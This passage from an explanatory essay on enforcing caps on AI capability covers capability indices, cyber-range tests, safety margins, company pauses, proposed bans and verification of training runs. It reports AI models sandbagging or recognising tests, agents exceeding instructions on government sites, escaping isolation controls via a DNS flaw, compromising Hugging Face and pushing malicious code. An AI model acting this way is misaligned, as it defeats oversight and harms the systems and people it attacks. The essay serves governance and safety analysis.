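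where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. As with the Elo formula, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated *C*, *D* and *a* together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model gets a high *C* by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high *D* if capable models do badly on it. The method can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The published scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

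A model with a given index score can have very different success rates on different tasks. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 mini, which scores about 142 on the index, got 78% on a set of maths contest problems but 19% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. A regulator who sets a limit as an index score still has to work out what a model with that score can do.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it can still compare models that have topped some of the benchmarks. This works only while other benchmarks remain hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example using the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The last row below extends the example to 98%, the score OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on a version of this test.

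| Score on the benchmark | Index score it implies | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 161.6 | ±0.75 |
| 95% | 176 | ±4 |
| 98% | About 181 | About ±10 |

The error grows because the curve flattens near the top. If *s* is the benchmark score, an error in it produces an error in the index that is 1 / (*a* × *s* × (1 − *s*)) times as large. The product *s*(1 − *s*) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0475 at 95%, so the same error in the score produces an index error 5.3 times as large. The example somewhat exaggerates the problem, since scores near 100% tend to vary less. But once models get nearly everything right on all the benchmarks, nobody can tell from an index whether a new model is slightly or vastly better than the last.

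*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how unstable such estimates can be. It estimates the length of task that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, a variant of METR's time horizon. The first result was 150 minutes. It fell to about 19 minutes when the analysis included made-up longer tasks, and to about nine minutes without the benchmarks that Astra topped.

An index also averages out differences that may matter for a cap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. An overall limit of 165 would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, the stronger model at software engineering.

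By late October, Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in. Under the same limit, Fable 5.1 would have become illegal even though the model itself had not changed. A regulator could prevent this by freezing one version of the index, but models would then reach the top of its benchmarks sooner.

### From no successes to no failures

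AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, shows how quickly a model can pass a capability limit. The test is a range, or simulated network, modelled on a company with strong security. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in.

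On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
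| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 tries imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. In a real company, defenders might notice an intruder and lock it out. The result is strong evidence that the models can find and carry out a long attack on their own, but weaker evidence that they would succeed against an alert defender.

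Other measures make the step from Sol to Astra look smaller. Lee puts Sol at 162 on the capability index, only four points below Astra. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

A modest improvement in a model can suddenly raise its success rate on long attacks, because a single failed step may ruin the whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps, for example, a model that can't recover from a mistake must get every one right.

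| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real models can retry many steps, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show why testers should count partial progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in only three of ten attempts but completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had never finished, but it had completed an average of 16 steps, half the total.

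### How large a margin

A cap needs a margin below the level that is actually dangerous, because models can improve after a test. A new version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the first version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference. But the new version also finished Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. Better software around an approved model can also make it more capable.

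The margin for the next generation of models depends on the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

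If tests are *t* months apart and the doubling time is *d* months, the stopping line has to be

danger line / 2^(*t*/*d*).

Suppose a regulator wants no model to manage 40-hour cyber tasks, and tests every six months. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every eight months, the regulator should stop development at about 24 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the regulator should stop at between 16 and 17 hours. A regulator who relied on the slower estimate when the faster one was true could approve a model that manages tasks of just under 24 hours, and six months later find one that manages tasks of nearly 58 hours. The regulator should therefore base the margin on the fastest plausible growth, even though this will sometimes stop development too early.

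Regulators need an easier test to warn them before a model passes one like Zero Energy, because a limit of 10% or 50% successful runs on Zero Energy would have given no warning between Sol and Astra. If they had treated the first completion of The Last Ones, an easier test, in April as an alarm, they would have had about five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy took five months to build, so testers need to start on a harder test well before models beat the current one.

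A regulator could also use an index to detect when progress is speeding up and the margin needs to grow. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace hadn't changed, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The regulator could respond to an alarm by testing more often, which would do less harm than an unnecessary stop.

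### Models that recognise tests or fail on purpose

All these calculations assume that the model is trying to succeed. If it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, 3,000 failures are no better evidence than three that it is below the limit. A model that can tell a test from real use could sandbag during tests and use its full ability elsewhere.

Test results are already hard to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed the AISI incident. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Their dispute is about behaviour, but a model that recognises tests could also hide its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report*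 (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and might recognise tests more often than it believes.

Developers can cause the same problem, because a cap gives them a reason to want low scores. A company could train its model to do badly on certain tasks, or put little effort into elicitation, which would be much harder to prove. Someone other than the developer should therefore run the decisive tests.

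If testers suspect a model is failing on purpose, they can train it briefly on the test tasks, which may bring out an ability it was holding back. They can also compare the results with other evidence. In a June progress report, METR (2026) drew on eight open-ended challenge tasks, public information about how AI performs in real use, and "noteworthy absences of evidence". If a model fails a programming test but does similar work for customers every day, either the test is flawed or the model is underperforming on it. There is less evidence from real use for unreleased models, because few people have used them.

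Using several independent tests also helps, because a good result on one may not carry over to another. When OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that others depend on more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What outside reviewers can check

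In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

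Their main reason for agreeing is a claim about what the models couldn't do, so it gets weaker as models become more capable. It also depends on tests that are becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that models had topped Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research.

METR's review was useful partly because it drew on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples found only in that version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the review was fairly light, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's account instead of testing the models. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

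In May, METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR saw far more internal data for its November assessment of Anthropic's research than it had in October, but readers could check less of METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

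## Making a limit hold across companies and countries

A failed test has no effect unless somebody can make the developer stop. The ways to do that differ in whom they bind, what they limit, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. In 2026, the companies that held back their most advanced models did so voluntarily.

### Companies that hold themselves back

OpenAI halted development of its latest models twice in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The July halt followed the cyberattack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites that attack and Astra's possible "Critical" rating as signs of growing risk. The September halt came after OpenAI's agents did more than people had asked while searching US government websites.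 In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

This promise bound only OpenAI, which alone judged when it had kept it. Outsiders could hardly tell how long the pause lasted. Condon places the decision on 25 September, and Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access. Those dates suggest a pause of four weeks, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the restart as 1 October, after 11 days. If that is right, training had resumed three weeks before the announcement.

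Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January without an incident to prompt it, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

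Anthropic's waiting period covers the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and what counts as safety work. It calls the waiting period an experiment, so it can also end the policy. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with access like an employee's. They might notice a breach, but Anthropic would face no penalty.

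Häggström was nearly speechless at how short the wait is. Even if AI needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits total only 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would total 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

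### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains what each would require:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
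- **Testing and auditing.** Government or licensed outside testers could block both releases and internal training.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at banks.
- **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model could not help to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond a capability threshold unless safety and security had improved to match.

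These rules limit the pace of progress but don't cap capability, since a company that keeps meeting the conditions may keep advancing indefinitely. The fifth principle comes closest to a cap, because a company that can't meet the conditions has to stay at the threshold.

A fixed waiting period becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a company finishes a frontier model every 120 days, a 90-day wait keeps the newest one out of capabilities research three quarters of the time. If AI helps the company finish one every 60 days, the newest model it may use for that research is always one or two generations old. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out only 12% of the time at the 120-day pace and 23% at the 60-day pace.

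The term "significantly more capable" needs a careful definition. A company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait, or use an unfinished version before training officially ends. Drafters could prevent both by applying the rule to unfinished versions and measuring improvement from the last model that went through a full wait.

OpenAI also wants a slower pace, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours joint action by the leading companies together with government intervention. It promises concrete proposals soon. The companies may need the government's help even to agree among themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, so a weak federal law wouldn't override a law like California's SB 27, which has a waiting period of its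 own.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton. The statement is not binding, but politicians have since written bills based on the idea.

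On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry. People who broke the restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A British bill also seeks a ban, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

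Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". OpenAI's record supports him, since both of its pauses came after its models had misbehaved outside the company. Waiting for another such incident is safe only if people can recover from it.

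A developer who risks prison needs to know before training whether the law covers the model. That depends largely on how the ban defines superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has the best-known definition, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but it would be of little help. GPT-6.2 Astra probably isn't superintelligent by this definition, since it fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests. Its developer can't be sure about the next model, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. Testing the model after training would be too late if developing it is already a crime.

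Prosecutors would struggle with the same wording, because they would have to prove that the model beats every living person at nearly everything, while the defence would need to find only a few tasks at which people still do better. They could probably convict only someone who had far exceeded the limit, and many of the ban's supporters think nobody could control the system by then.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, so governments can control the material without waiting for a finished bomb. A department of AI could similarly publish limits on compute, pretraining loss or test scores and prosecute anyone who exceeded them. Developers would know the limits in advance, but the department would have to keep revising them.

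A law could also forbid particular conduct. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti helped write, would prohibit AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. The first rule is much clearer than a ban on superintelligence, because a company knows whether it is using AI to improve AI. That rule would also forbid what companies do now, since Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research.

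### What governments have agreed

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is an agreement with companies, not between states. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

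The accord doesn't limit capability or speed and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help a later cap, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check a limit sooner than newcomers. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Amazon, which makes the strongest American open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

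Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Their governments also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after he and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks.

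The United States and China have agreed to talk and exchange information, but neither has accepted a limit. A cap would probably be harder to sell to the United States, because it would start losing its lead at once, while the cap would constrain China little until China reached the limit. Trump said that those who want to slow American AI do so "because we're leading China by a lot".

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out its aims on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal and commits nobody. "Human oversight" could mean anything from approving each action to being able to switch the system off. Business Quarter reported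 in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the British ban is unlikely to get his government's help soon.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Training, until OpenAI is satisfied | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of new models in capabilities research | Anthropic | None |
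| White House accord | Six companies, morally | Neither capability nor pace | Company teams, outside auditors and boards | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Companies at or near the frontier | Pace | Government or licensed testers | Blocked training or release |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developers under US law | Superintelligence | New federal department | Up to 20 years in prison |
| US–China understandings | The two governments | Neither capability nor pace | Nobody | None |
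| Manchester Compact | Countries that join | Still to negotiate | Independent checkers, as proposed | Still to negotiate |

### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model gives the company a reason not to release it. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

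A rule that applies only to releases would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was testing models internally with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

A cap therefore has to apply from the start of training, or at least from the first internal use, as Amodei's first principle does. This is harder to enforce than a rule about products, because product releases are public, while only people with access to a company's computers can see which model its research agents are running. For example, Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, but the public's only evidence of this is the company's own statement.

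### Followers three months behind

On 3 December 2026, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind. If the leading companies stopped at today's level and everybody else kept their pace, anyone could download a model at that level by about March 2027. Anthropic's six-week delay is about half of that lead.

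The gap may be longer than Raschka's figure, which comes from benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The leaders' unreleased models are further ahead. The followers might also slow down if the leaders stopped, because they can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the answers of the leaders' models. At half their present pace, they would need six months to close a three-month gap.

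Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, so open-weight developers have to obey the limit before they publish. Since the strongest of them are Chinese, a purely American cap would give the United States little more than a few months to reach an agreement with China.

### Stolen weights

A thief gets a model without doing any of the training that a compute limit restricts. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes

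8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. Chip records would show nothing unusual.

Companies can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about three months. Anthropic is using its delay partly for such security work. It has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and, according to The Straits Times, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

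A model could also copy itself to somebody else's computers, which would put the copy outside the developer's control and perhaps outside the country whose law set the cap. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's experimental models used a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach outside services despite an internet block.

### Finding a secret training run

Large training runs are hard to hide today. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100 chips at the speed used earlier. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the site needs about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Power companies, chip sellers and anyone studying satellite photographs would have a chance to notice.

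Better methods shrink these numbers, as the table shows for Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a sixfold gain each year.

| Years after the cap starts | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 1 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

After two years, the secret run would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

Chip records help to find large numbers of missing chips. But if a country has five million advanced chips and its records account for 99% of them, the missing 1% is 50,000 chips, more than enough for a secret training run today. Smuggled chips may not be in the records at all. The records also show only who owns a chip and perhaps where it is, not what it computes.

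Inspectors can find out more by visiting to count the chips, read the power meters and compare both with the training plan. They can also repeat parts of a training run. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, redo the training from the copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the copy at the end. If the developer has faked 5% of the intervals, checking 60 random intervals gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake.

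Even after verifying that a declared training run was honest, inspectors have to rule out undeclared runs by accounting for all the time on every chip. Reinforcement learning makes that harder because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, just as it does when serving customers. Thorough inspections also expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones, so governments may refuse the most informative checks.

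Inspectors can't detect a breach of a waiting period by counting chips, because using a new model a week early takes no extra hardware. They would need the company's logs of who used which model and for what. Embedded evaluators could read these logs, but a company that wanted to cheat might label capabilities research as safety work. Inspectors also can't find a better training method that exists only in researchers' notes.

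Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out, such as a false label, a model trained to fail tests, or a site missing from the inspectors' list. They are most useful when many people know about the breach. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63% if 100 people know and 18% if 20 know. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which should make reporting more likely there. Employees in countries where reporting could mean prison are less likely to come forward.

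As AI takes over more of the research, a company will need fewer people to carry out a secret project, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. A law could counter this by requiring a minimum number of employees, including some outside the research team, to review the records of every large run.
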